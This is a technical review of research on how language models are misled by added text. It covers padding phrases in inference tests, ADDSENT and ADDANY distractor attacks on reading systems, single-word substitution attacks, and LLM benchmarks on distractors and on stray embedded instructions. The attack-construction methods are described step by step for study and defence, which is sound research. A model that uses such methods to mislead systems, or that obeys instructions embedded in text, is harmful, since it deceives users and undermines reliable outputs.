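$$\alpha_t = \frac{\lVert i_t \rVert}{\lVert i_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert i_n \rVert}$$

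If the gates let little of a word into the cell, the word has little effect on the sentence vector. This would help protect the encoder against padding if the gates stayed nearly closed while it read "and true is true".

But attention alone does not protect a system from padding, because the one by Balazs and colleagues also has attention and lost 23 points. The query may explain the difference. Their system compares each word's state with the average of all the states, to which the padding contributes heavily, while gated attention needs no query.

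Chen and colleagues' system has other advantages that could explain its result. It builds part of each word's vector from the word's letters, and its competition version averages the predictions of five networks. When Chen and colleagues removed gated attention from a single network, accuracy on ordinary matched pairs dropped only from 73.5% to 72.8%. Nobody seems to have run the padding tests on that reduced network, so it is still a guess that gated attention explains the result.

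### Too many "neutral" answers

Naik and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to matching on shared words. In their view, the systems treat similarity between the two sentences as a sign of entailment, and predict "neutral" when padding either sentence makes the two less similar.

The plain BiLSTM's errors fit this well. Wrong "neutral" labels made up 38.5% of them without padding and 75.9% on length mismatch. Per 100 pairs, these labels rose from about 11 to 38, while its other errors fell from 18 to 12. In Nie and Bansal's system, however, the other errors rose too, from about 17 to 28 per 100 pairs, so a shift towards "neutral" explains only part of its drop in accuracy.

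Naik and colleagues included the negation test because annotators often wrote contradictions by adding words like "not". Naik and colleagues blamed strong negation words for 13 of 100 sampled mistakes by Nie and Bansal's system on ordinary pairs, and they expected the added "not" to produce more false contradictions. They found no such increase, and the extra errors were again mostly false "neutral" answers.

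Comparing the two hypothesis tests roughly shows how much the negation itself matters. Replacing "and true is true" with "and false is not true" lowered the accuracy of the five BiLSTM systems by a further 3 to 8 points, but most of their loss had already occurred with the first phrase, which contains no negation.

### Learning to ignore one phrase

To find out whether training could fix the problem, Naik and colleagues retrained two of the systems on the original training pairs plus a copy of each pair with "and false is not true" added to the end of the hypothesis. They then tested both systems on this phrase and on a new one.

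| Test pairs | Plain BiLSTM | Nie and Bansal |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 70.2 | 66.6 |
| "false is not true", as in training | 68.9 | 49.3 |
| "green is not red", not in training | 49.0 | 49.9 |

The plain BiLSTM learned to ignore the phrase almost perfectly, so neither its recurrence nor its mean pooling prevented this. But learning to ignore that phrase did not help it ignore others. Padding that varies from pair to pair might train an encoder to ignore irrelevant text more generally, as the Wikipedia sentences apparently did for the pooled encoders of Maini and colleagues.

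Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used far fewer padded pairs, and only to briefly fine-tune systems already trained on MultiNLI. They argue that the original training data is at fault if this closes the gap between performance on ordinary and padded pairs, and that the model is at fault otherwise. They tested ESIM, which has BiLSTM layers but also lets the words of each sentence attend to the words of the other, and decomposable attention, which has no recurrence.

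After training on only 100 padded examples, ESIM regained more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on both word overlap and negation, and kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The non-recurrent system also recovered quickly. Since the padding was the same in training and testing, these systems may have learned only the specific phrase, like the retrained BiLSTM.

The extra training did not help on length mismatch, and Liu and colleagues classify this result as a weakness of the model. But ESIM had very little room to improve, because the twenty added words had lowered its score by only 2.5 points before the extra training.

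### Comparing the sentences word by word

ESIM's small loss is strong evidence against blaming recurrence, because ESIM also reads the padded premise with a BiLSTM. Unlike the other systems, it can match a word in the hypothesis directly to its counterpart in the premise, however much padding surrounds it. Three of the four strong systems were built for *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, a competition that did not allow attention between the sentences. Each system had to compress the premise into one vector without access to the hypothesis, and the padding altered that vector.

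Transformers usually read the two sentences together, so they should also cope well with a padded premise. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, reran the tests on three of them:

| Model | No padding | Length mismatch | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 83.7 | 61.2 | 57.3 |
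| XLNet | 89.2 | 87.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 87.5 | 64.3 | 59.0 |

These transformers lost 2.0 to 2.5 points on length mismatch, about the same as ESIM. Training on huge collections of text before any sentence pairs may have helped them, but ESIM did as well without it.

On the negation test, the transformers lost 29 to 31 points of accuracy, more than the plain BiLSTM's 19, but still scored higher. Aspillaga and colleagues correctly conclude that the models are fragile to strong negation words, but adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis was enough to lower the transformers' accuracy by 18 to 26 points. The negated phrase lowered it by another 4 points for BERT, 5 for RoBERTa and 11 for XLNet.

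BERT and XLNet, like the BiLSTMs, most often erred by labelling entailed hypotheses as neutral, whereas RoBERTa most often erred by labelling neutral ones as entailed. A loss of similarity between the sentences can't easily explain RoBERTa's errors.

Aspillaga and colleagues then varied the number of repetitions for XLNet. Adding one to five copies of "and true is true" to the premise made no difference. In the hypothesis, a single copy lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies raised it again, almost to the level without padding. Perhaps a single copy resembles another claim that the premise should support, while five are recognisable as noise. A failure of memory would instead lower accuracy further as padding was added.

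### Newer reruns

Larger transformers have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion weights. The best accuracy on each part of Naik and colleagues' stress tests ranged from 76.8% to 90.6%. On the hardest part, the best model was still 14.4 points below its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

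In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave similar tests to chat models without training them on the task. They varied the negated phrase, for example "and green is not red". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when it answered directly, and from 83.0% to 67.3% when it saw worked examples and reasoned step by step.

They also added phrases such as "and red is red" five times in different places. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 81.3% without padding, 79.7% with the phrases at the end of the premise and 71.2% with them at the end of the hypothesis. As with the transformers of 2020, padding the premise did less harm than padding the hypothesis.

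GPT-4 is now several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated these padding tests on the leading models of 2026. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) covers a related skill, handling negation that does affect the answer. Three of its seven small open models, including Qwen3-8B, scored above 85% on all its tests. The other four stayed below 60% when the two statements were about different events.

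## Adversarial sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to each passage a sentence that, unlike a phrase such as "and true is true", looks like the answer to the question but is about something else. Adding one such sentence lowered the average score of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Fifteen of the sixteen had recurrent layers, but the one without them lost just as large a share of its score, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the drop. Most of the evidence suggests that the systems relied on matching words shared with the question.

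### The task and the F1 score

The questions come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Paid online workers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying from the paragraph.

A system gets partial credit if its answer overlaps with the correct one. Let $P$ be the share of the system's words that occur in the correct answer, and $R$ the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave. The F1 score is

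$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "late 1920s" and the system answers "in the late 1920s". The score ignores articles and punctuation, so two of the system's three remaining words are correct. Then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.8$. If a question has several accepted answers, the one that gives the highest score is used. The system's F1 score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100. A stricter measure, exact match, gives credit only for a completely correct answer.

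### How ADDSENT writes a distractor

Jia and Liang's main method, ADDSENT, turns the question into a misleading statement. Their example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary, and names and numbers with the word whose vector is closest. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
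2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one, from a fixed list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

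This leaves up to five approved sentences. ADDSENT adds each one in turn to the end of the paragraph, runs the system, and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer. If the first step finds no word to change, or no sentence passes the fourth step, ADDSENT leaves the paragraph unchanged.

The distractor in the example keeps four of the question's six content words ("division", "handles", "television" and "distribution"), but it isn't about ABC. Jia and Liang checked 100 sentences that had misled one of the systems and found only one that a reader could take as a real answer. There, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

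### Three other adversaries

ADDONESENT adds one of the approved sentences at random. It needs no access to the system, so every system gets the same sentence.

ADDANY adds ten words in any order, grammatical or not. It starts with random common words and improves them one position at a time. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the system's expected F1 score, calculated from the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers. The search makes up to six passes over the ten positions, restarts from four more word sequences if the first three passes fail, and stops once the system's answer shares no words with the correct one. The result is gibberish containing many words from the question.

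ADDCOMMON works the same way but doesn't add the question's words to the list of common words it tries. Both methods can run the system thousands of times for a single question and need its probabilities, whereas ADDSENT needs only the system's answers to at most five versions of the paragraph.

### Scores of systems and people

Jia and Liang developed the methods on two recurrent systems, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. They tested on 1,000 random questions from the part of SQuAD reserved for development. The F1 scores were:

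| Added text | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| ADDONESENT | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| ADDSENT | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| ADDCOMMON | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| ADDANY | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The four systems' average score fell from 75.7 to 31.3 under ADDSENT and to 6.7 under ADDANY. Jia and Liang then ran ADDSENT and ADDONESENT on twelve systems they had not used during development, and none was robust. Across all sixteen systems, the average was 36.4 under ADDSENT and 46.6 under ADDONESENT, so a single random distractor lowered the average about three quarters as much as the worst of five.

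People did much better. Three online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Their score fell 3.4 points under ADDONESENT, from 92.6 to 89.2. It fell to 79.5 under ADDSENT, but that figure exaggerates the effect of the distractors. ADDSENT keeps the worst result from up to five groups of people, and with five groups, at least one is fairly likely to make a mistake for unrelated reasons. When people answered correctly without the added sentence but incorrectly with it, they took their wrong answer from that sentence in only 27.3% of cases.

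### Matching on shared words

Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four main systems had answered correctly before ADDSENT added a sentence. When a system then got one wrong, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

They call the underlying weakness overstability. Changing "ABC" to "NBC" makes the sentence irrelevant to the question, but the system still treats it as answering the question. Image classifiers often have the opposite problem of being too sensitive, because a tiny change that leaves a picture's content the same can change the label.

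Two patterns in the results support this diagnosis. First, 41.5% of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. A close match between the question and the correct sentence apparently helped the model choose that sentence over the distractor.

The second concerns question length. Questions of at most eight words made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes but only 11.8% of its failures. If ADDSENT changes just one word of a long question, the adversarial sentence still shares many words with it, but in a short question the changed word may have been the only useful one.

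A later paper, *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), tested the diagnosis more directly on QANet, a reading system without recurrent layers. It estimated how much each word of the question contributed to the system's answer. For "Who was Count of Melfi", QANet relied on "Melfi" and largely ignored "Count". The distractor "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" misled it, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not. Of 1,000 distractors for questions that QANet had answered correctly, 508 misled it. Distractors that lacked a noun or adjective on which QANet relied heavily failed to mislead it 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. Word matching therefore predicts some, but far from all, of QANet's errors.

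The choice of replacement words also makes ADDSENT harder for these systems. For names and numbers, the method picks the word with the closest vector, so "NBC" and "ABC" are nearly the same input to the network. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) points out a similar problem with antonyms. "Domestic" and "foreign" appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors are similar too. Some of the confusion therefore exists before the first recurrent step. Among 100 distractors that misled the BiDAF ensemble, 75 had a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date.

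Training on SQuAD did little to teach the systems these distinctions. According to Wang and Bansal, the sentence with the answer resembles the question in most cases, and no other sentence in the paragraph is a similarly good match. A system that looks for the best match is therefore rarely wrong in training. Even Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression, a simple classifier that relies heavily on shared words and grammatical relations, picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time.

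Shared words can't fully explain the drop in scores, because ADDCOMMON lowered the average to 46.1 without deliberately using any word from the question. ADDCOMMON and ADDANY also both search for sequences that exploit quirks of a particular network. ADDANY sequences aimed at the single Match-LSTM lowered the single BiDAF's score only to 57.1, while those aimed at BiDAF itself lowered it to 4.8. ADDSENT sentences carried over much better, lowering BiDAF's score to 40.3 when aimed at Match-LSTM and 34.3 when aimed at BiDAF. The low ADDANY scores therefore reflect a thorough search for one network's weak spots more than a weakness that all the networks share, for which ADDSENT is better evidence.

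### Why recurrence is not the main cause

The explanations for the BiLSTM's failures on padded film reviews mostly don't apply here. Neither BiDAF nor Match-LSTM compresses the paragraph into one vector. In *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced BiDAF, a BiLSTM reads the paragraph and another pass of it reads the question. The system keeps the state $h_t$ of every word in the paragraph and the state $u_j$ of every word in the question, and compares each pair:

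$$S_{tj} = w \cdot [\,h_t \,;\, u_j \,;\, h_t \odot u_j\,]$$

Training sets the vector $w$. Attention uses these scores to add information about the question to each word's state, and two more BiLSTM layers process the result. The system then gives every word in the paragraph a probability of being the start of the answer and a probability of being the end. The Match-LSTM model in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) also keeps a state for every word. Its LSTM reads the paragraph together with an attention-weighted version of the question, which it recomputes at each word.

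With this kind of output, a distractor can win even if it leaves the memory of the correct answer intact. Suppose the first word of the correct answer has a score of 5 and every other word a negligible one. The correct word then gets nearly all of the probability. If the distractor adds a word with a score of 6, that word gets

$$\frac{e^6}{e^5 + e^6} \approx 0.73$$

although the score of the correct word is still 5. (The numbers are invented.) In a few of BiDAF's mistakes, the two positions visibly came apart. The single network gave an answer of more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures, which can happen when the start is still in the right place and only the end has moved to the distractor.

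Distance is also an unlikely explanation, because the paragraphs average only about 155 words, the distractors are about 10 to 14 words long, and most answers depend on a single nearby sentence. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) manually checked 50 SQuAD questions and found that 92% of the answerable ones needed only one sentence.

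The comparison with systems that have no recurrence is more telling:

| System | Recurrent layers | No added sentence | ADDSENT | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 50.4 | 23.2 | 46% |
| Match-LSTM, single | Yes | 71.4 | 27.3 | 38% |
| BiDAF, single | Yes | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45% |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | Yes | 78.5 | 46.6 | 59% |
| QANet | No | 84.6 | 45.2 | 53% |

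The logistic regression kept about the same share of its score as BiDAF. The QANet result comes from *QANet* (2018), which introduced the system. Its score without a distractor is from SQuAD's full test set, so that row is only roughly comparable. QANet replaces recurrent layers with attention and convolution, which combines neighbouring words, but it did no better under ADDSENT than the recurrent Mnemonic Reader. The paper suggests that what robustness QANet has comes from its training data, which included machine-made paraphrases.

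If these systems relied especially on the last words they read, moving the distractor should change their scores. Wang and Bansal tested this on a version of BiDAF with an additional attention layer and better word vectors. Trained on ordinary SQuAD, it scored 42.5 with the distractor at the end of the paragraph, 41.5 at the beginning and 40.5 at a random place. By contrast, the performance of Maini and colleagues' final-state BiLSTM depended heavily on where the unrelated text was.

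### Comparing the words of the passage with one another

The Mnemonic Reader was about 6 points ahead of the other systems under both ADDSENT and ADDONESENT. Jia and Liang suspect that its self-alignment layer helped. As Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, such a layer compares each word of the passage with every other word of the passage:

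$$B_{ij} = f(h_i, h_j) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Here $f$ measures how similar two states are, and the system uses these scores to add information from related words to each word's state. This may help it gather several pieces of evidence for the correct answer, while only one sentence supports the fake answer. The reinforced version repeats the comparison three times, using earlier rounds to refine later ones. Hu and colleagues report that it beat previous systems by more than 6 points on both tests.

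That explanation is plausible but weakly supported. No one in these studies retested the model without the layer, and the Mnemonic Reader differs from the others in more than this layer. Wang and Bansal's extended BiDAF also has self-attention, but it scored only 42.5 under ADDSENT despite being the better system on ordinary questions.

### Selecting a sentence before answering

Min and colleagues tried to keep the distractor out of the reading system's input. Their selector scores each sentence of the paragraph on whether it answers the question. On SQuAD's ordinary paragraphs, the top-scoring sentence was correct 91.2% of the time. For the tests with distractors, they passed only the top-scoring sentence to one of two recurrent readers, DCN+ or the simpler S-Reader. They also measured how well each reader did when given the correct sentence.

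| Reader | Input | No added sentence | ADDSENT | ADDONESENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+ | Whole paragraph | 83.1 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| DCN+ | Sentence from the selector | 79.2 | 59.7 | 67.5 |
| DCN+ | Correct sentence | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| S-Reader | Whole paragraph | 79.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 |
| S-Reader | Sentence from the selector | 78.7 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| S-Reader | Correct sentence | 84.3 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

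Sentence selection raised DCN+'s score by 7.1 points under ADDSENT but made almost no difference to S-Reader's. Both readers scored above 82 when given the correct sentence, so they could usually extract the answer when they didn't have to find the sentence themselves.

The selector encodes each sentence separately with a BiLSTM, so the distractor can't disturb the recurrent states of the correct sentence. With the selector, DCN+ still lost 19.5 points to ADDSENT, compared with 30.5 when it read whole paragraphs. S-Reader lost 20.2, compared with 22.2. Nearly all of S-Reader's loss therefore remains when the sentences can't interfere with each other, most likely because the selector often chose the distractor over the correct sentence. For DCN+, about a third of the loss disappears. Interference in the recurrent states could account for some of that third, but so could DCN+'s attention, which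 lets the words of the whole paragraph interact.

### Training with distractors

If the systems learned to match words because that works on SQuAD, training them with distractors should correct this. Jia and Liang tested this on BiDAF. Paying workers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected sentences from the first three steps. They trained one network on the original questions and another on the original questions plus a copy of each with a distractor.

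| Test | Original training | With distractors in training |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| ADDSENT | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| ADDSENTMOD | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained network seemed to have nearly overcome the problem, but its score dropped to 39.2 on ADDSENTMOD, barely above that of the network without the extra training. ADDSENTMOD makes two superficial changes. It puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The network had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in its training. Naik and colleagues' BiLSTM had a similar problem, since it learned to ignore "false is not true" but not "green is not red".

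Wang and Bansal removed both shortcuts. They put each training distractor at a random place in the paragraph, and drew its fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type. In both kinds of retraining, distractors made up 20% of the training examples. The extended BiDAF had these F1 scores:

| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the start | At a random place | At the start, new fake answers |
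|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With ADDSENT distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Varying both the distractor's position and the fake answers during training lowered the score on ordinary questions by about 1 point and raised every score with a distractor to at least 76. Varying the position mattered more than varying the fake answers. A network trained with the distractor always first scored 79.8 when it also came first in testing, but 60.2 when it came last. When training varied the position but took the fake answers from the fixed list, testing with new fake answers lowered the score only from 77.4 to 73.7.

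The network learned to reject distractors with its recurrent layers still in place, which is about the clearest evidence that the original failure came from the training data. This doesn't show that the network learned to understand what a sentence is about. All the test distractors were still made the same way, by combining an altered question with a fake answer, and a different kind of misleading sentence might cause it to fail again.

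Wang and Bansal also gave the network two extra inputs for each word, showing whether a synonym or an antonym of that word occurs in the other text. With varied training, these inputs raised the ADDSENT score from 77.0 to 78.9. Without it, they raised the score by only about 2 points, to 44.6, presumably because ordinary SQuAD questions rarely require the network to pay attention to antonyms. Of the final network's remaining errors under ADDSENT, 46 were answers from the distractor, and 88 were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor.

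Transformers can pick up the same shortcuts. *Power in Numbers* (2024) reports that ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer, scored 84.2 on paragraphs with one distractor at the end after training on paragraphs of that kind. It scored below 35 with two or more distractors at the end and below 26 with any at the start. After training with four or five distractors, it scored above 75 with any number from zero to five at the end. This training also improved scores on most tests with distractors at the start, but oddly not with a single one there, where the score stayed below 40.

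### Pretrained transformers on the same test

Aspillaga and colleagues tested the large versions of three transformers against all four adversaries. For ADDANY and ADDCOMMON, they reused sequences that Jia and Liang's search had found for other systems, and reported the worst result. They measured exact matches, which gives lower percentages than F1.

| Model | No added text | ADDONESENT | ADDSENT | ADDANY | ADDCOMMON |
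|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 52.5 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 84.3 |

The transformers kept 68% to 72% of their score under ADDSENT, while Match-LSTM kept 41%. Sequences of common words that had worked against other systems hardly affected the transformers, which again suggests that those sequences exploit quirks of particular networks. Grammatical sentences that resembled the question still lowered the transformers' scores by more than 20 points.

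The lack of recurrence probably doesn't explain the difference. QANet has no recurrence either and did much worse, but it is smaller and wasn't pretrained on large collections of text. Even pretraining doesn't guarantee an advantage. *QAInfomax* (2019) reports F1 scores for the smaller BERT-base of 51.0 under ADDSENT and 63.4 under ADDONESENT, slightly below the scores of both of Min and colleagues' recurrent readers on whole paragraphs. Different teams ran these tests, so small differences mean little, but BERT-base clearly had no large lead.

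Some defences improve the scores without training on distractors. During training, they make small changes to the word vectors, chosen to make the task as hard as possible, so that the model learns to give stable answers. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) applies this idea during pretraining and raises F1 under ADDSENT by 6.4 points for BERT-base and 3.4 for RoBERTa-large. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5 points for RoBERTa-base, and about 1 more with a method tailored to passages and questions. These gains are much smaller than those from training on distractors, but they can't come from the model recognising how Jia and Liang construct their distractors.

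The highest scores come from models trained on ADDSENT examples. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained two sizes of ELECTRA on a mixture of 80% ordinary questions and 20% ADDSENT examples. The 110-million-weight model rose from 68.9% to 88.4% exact matches under ADDSENT. The 14-million-weight model rose from 54.0% to 66.6%, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 78.2% to 62.9%. They conclude that the small model lacks the capacity to learn both kinds of question.

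The larger model's result needs some caution. Its score on ordinary questions also rose, from 85.5% to 90.0%, which is surprising for training meant to make it resist distractors. Jia and Liang made their approved sentences from SQuAD's development questions, so if the training examples came from that collection, they may have included some of the test paragraphs. The study also did not test distractors in new positions or with new fake answers, the changes under which the retrained BiDAF had done poorly.

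Plausible but misleading text remains a problem for much larger language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four such paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score from 91.1 to 77.0. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) still finds that a language model is less accurate when it receives distracting documents.

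## Distraction in models without recurrence

A transformer has no running state that added words could overwrite, but transformers also failed when padding changed the hypothesis of a sentence pair and when a distractor shared words with the question. Recurrence therefore can't be the only cause of such failures. It could still contribute to them in recurrent encoders, because two kinds of network can make the same mistake for different reasons.

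### Replacing a single word

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, attacked recurrent networks and transformers with the same methods. They compared three models that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative: a BiLSTM with attention, BERT, and a three-layer BERT without pretraining. They used 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly. Each attack replaced one word in a review and succeeded if the predicted label flipped. The strongest attack blanked out each word in turn to find the most influential one, then tried replacements for it until one worked. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

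| Replaced word | BiLSTM with attention | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Any word, by a synonym | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Word with the least attention | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Word with the most attention | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Most influential word | 79 | 52 | 53 |

The transformers withstood most of the attacks better than the BiLSTM, even without pretraining, but the strongest attack still succeeded about half the time. The large gap between the models when the attack targeted the most-attended word may come partly from how attention was measured. In the BiLSTM, the attention weights directly determine the vector that the classifier receives. For BERT, Hsieh and colleagues used the average weights of the first layer, whose output passes through many more layers before it reaches the classifier.

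In some of the successful attacks, the model's answer was not clearly wrong. When people judged reviews altered by a gentler version of the strongest attack, they chose the original label for only 52.1% of those that had fooled the BiLSTM and 68.8% of those that had fooled BERT. With two possible labels, 52.1% is close to chance, so many of the altered reviews probably no longer had a clear sentiment.

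The transformer was also less vulnerable than the LSTM in translation. Attacks that changed up to three input words to force a chosen word into the output succeeded in 27.5% of cases against an LSTM system and 10.5% against a transformer. One typing error per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score from 25.1 to 13.4 and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. However, the transformer was a ready-made public model, while the researchers trained the LSTM themselves, so the two systems may have differed in more than architecture.

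Hsieh and colleagues explain the difference by how far a change spreads. In a simplified attention layer, the score that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W^Q (W^K)^{\top} x_j$$

where training sets the matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$. Changing word $j$ by $\Delta x$ alters only one of the scores that each other word computes. If the word vectors point in random directions in $d$ dimensions and $\Delta x$ has length at most $\delta$, the expected size of that alteration is at most

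$$\frac{C\delta}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C = \lVert W^Q \rVert\, \lVert W^K \rVert$$

For $d = 768$, as in standard BERT, this is about 4% of $C\delta$. In a recurrent network, the changed word alters every later state. Changing one word moved the LSTM's states by 83% of their length on average and BERT's by 56%, which fits this account. But the proof covers only a single layer and a small change, and real word vectors are not random. In BERT's higher layers, the effect of the change also spread to the whole sentence.

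Other experiments give conflicting results about which architecture is more robust. In *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020), changing one word in Amazon reviews lowered accuracy by 3 points for an LSTM and by 1 point for DistilBERT, a small transformer. A convolutional network, which has no recurrence, lost 2.7 points, although the attack on it had access to the network's internals. In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which also tested translation systems, transformers appeared less robust than LSTMs when the attack replaced words with close neighbours in vector space. All these attacks replace words instead of adding them, so the results are only indirect evidence about distraction.

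### Unrelated text and look-alikes in NoisyBench

Tests on large language models add much more text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built NoisyBench from 2,766 questions in eleven existing tests, which cover searching documents, reasoning, tool use, social bias and other aspects of alignment. They asked every question under four conditions:

- with no added text
- with random documents
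- with random conversations between other users and a chatbot
- with look-alike text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it

The look-alikes for the document questions came from the original tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated those for other questions, and a filter removed any that changed or revealed the answer. Most of the added texts were over 12,000 tokens long and came before the question.

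| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random conversations | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

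Unrelated text lowered every model's accuracy, so distraction does not require recurrence. Look-alike documents lowered it the most for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7 points with random documents and 30 with look-alikes, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 18 with random documents and 25 with look-alikes.

The scores are harmonic means, which a single very low result can pull down sharply. Even a small drop on one test can greatly lower the mean if that test's score was already near zero. Look-alikes cut the DeepSeek-R1-Distill model's harmonic mean by 81%, but its ordinary average by only 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary averages would be 80.2 without added text, 74.2 with random documents and 57.0 with look-alikes, so the gap between unrelated text and look-alikes is not an effect of the averaging.

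The gap between the effects of random and look-alike documents depends on the task. On MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 without added text, 81.0 with random documents and 33.0 with look-alikes. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, it scored 87.7, 81.3 and 83.2 in the same three conditions, so look-alikes lowered the score no more than random documents did.

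Lee and colleagues argue that the models mistake similar text for useful information. They grouped the added texts by similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer. Longer added texts did not lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that similarity matters more than length. In a separate test with simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B attended more to the irrelevant sentences when it answered incorrectly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, because a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong might attend to more of the text.

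Training made the models more or less easily distracted, depending on the method. With look-alikes, Qwen3-4B scored 24.6 without this training. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered the score to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself, raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved less, from 41.6 to 44.4.

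### Larger models and stray instructions

In further tests by Lee and colleagues, larger Qwen3 models generally resisted distractors better, though they improved little beyond 14 billion weights. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, found the opposite trend for text that resembles instructions. To give an invented example, if a user asks for a translation of an email thread containing the remark "keep it to two sentences", the model should translate the remark, not obey it.

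Their benchmark, DistractionIF, places three such remarks in each text. A response passes only if it carries out the user's task, has the right format and follows none of the remarks. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgments for each of several representative models. When the Qwen3 models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion.

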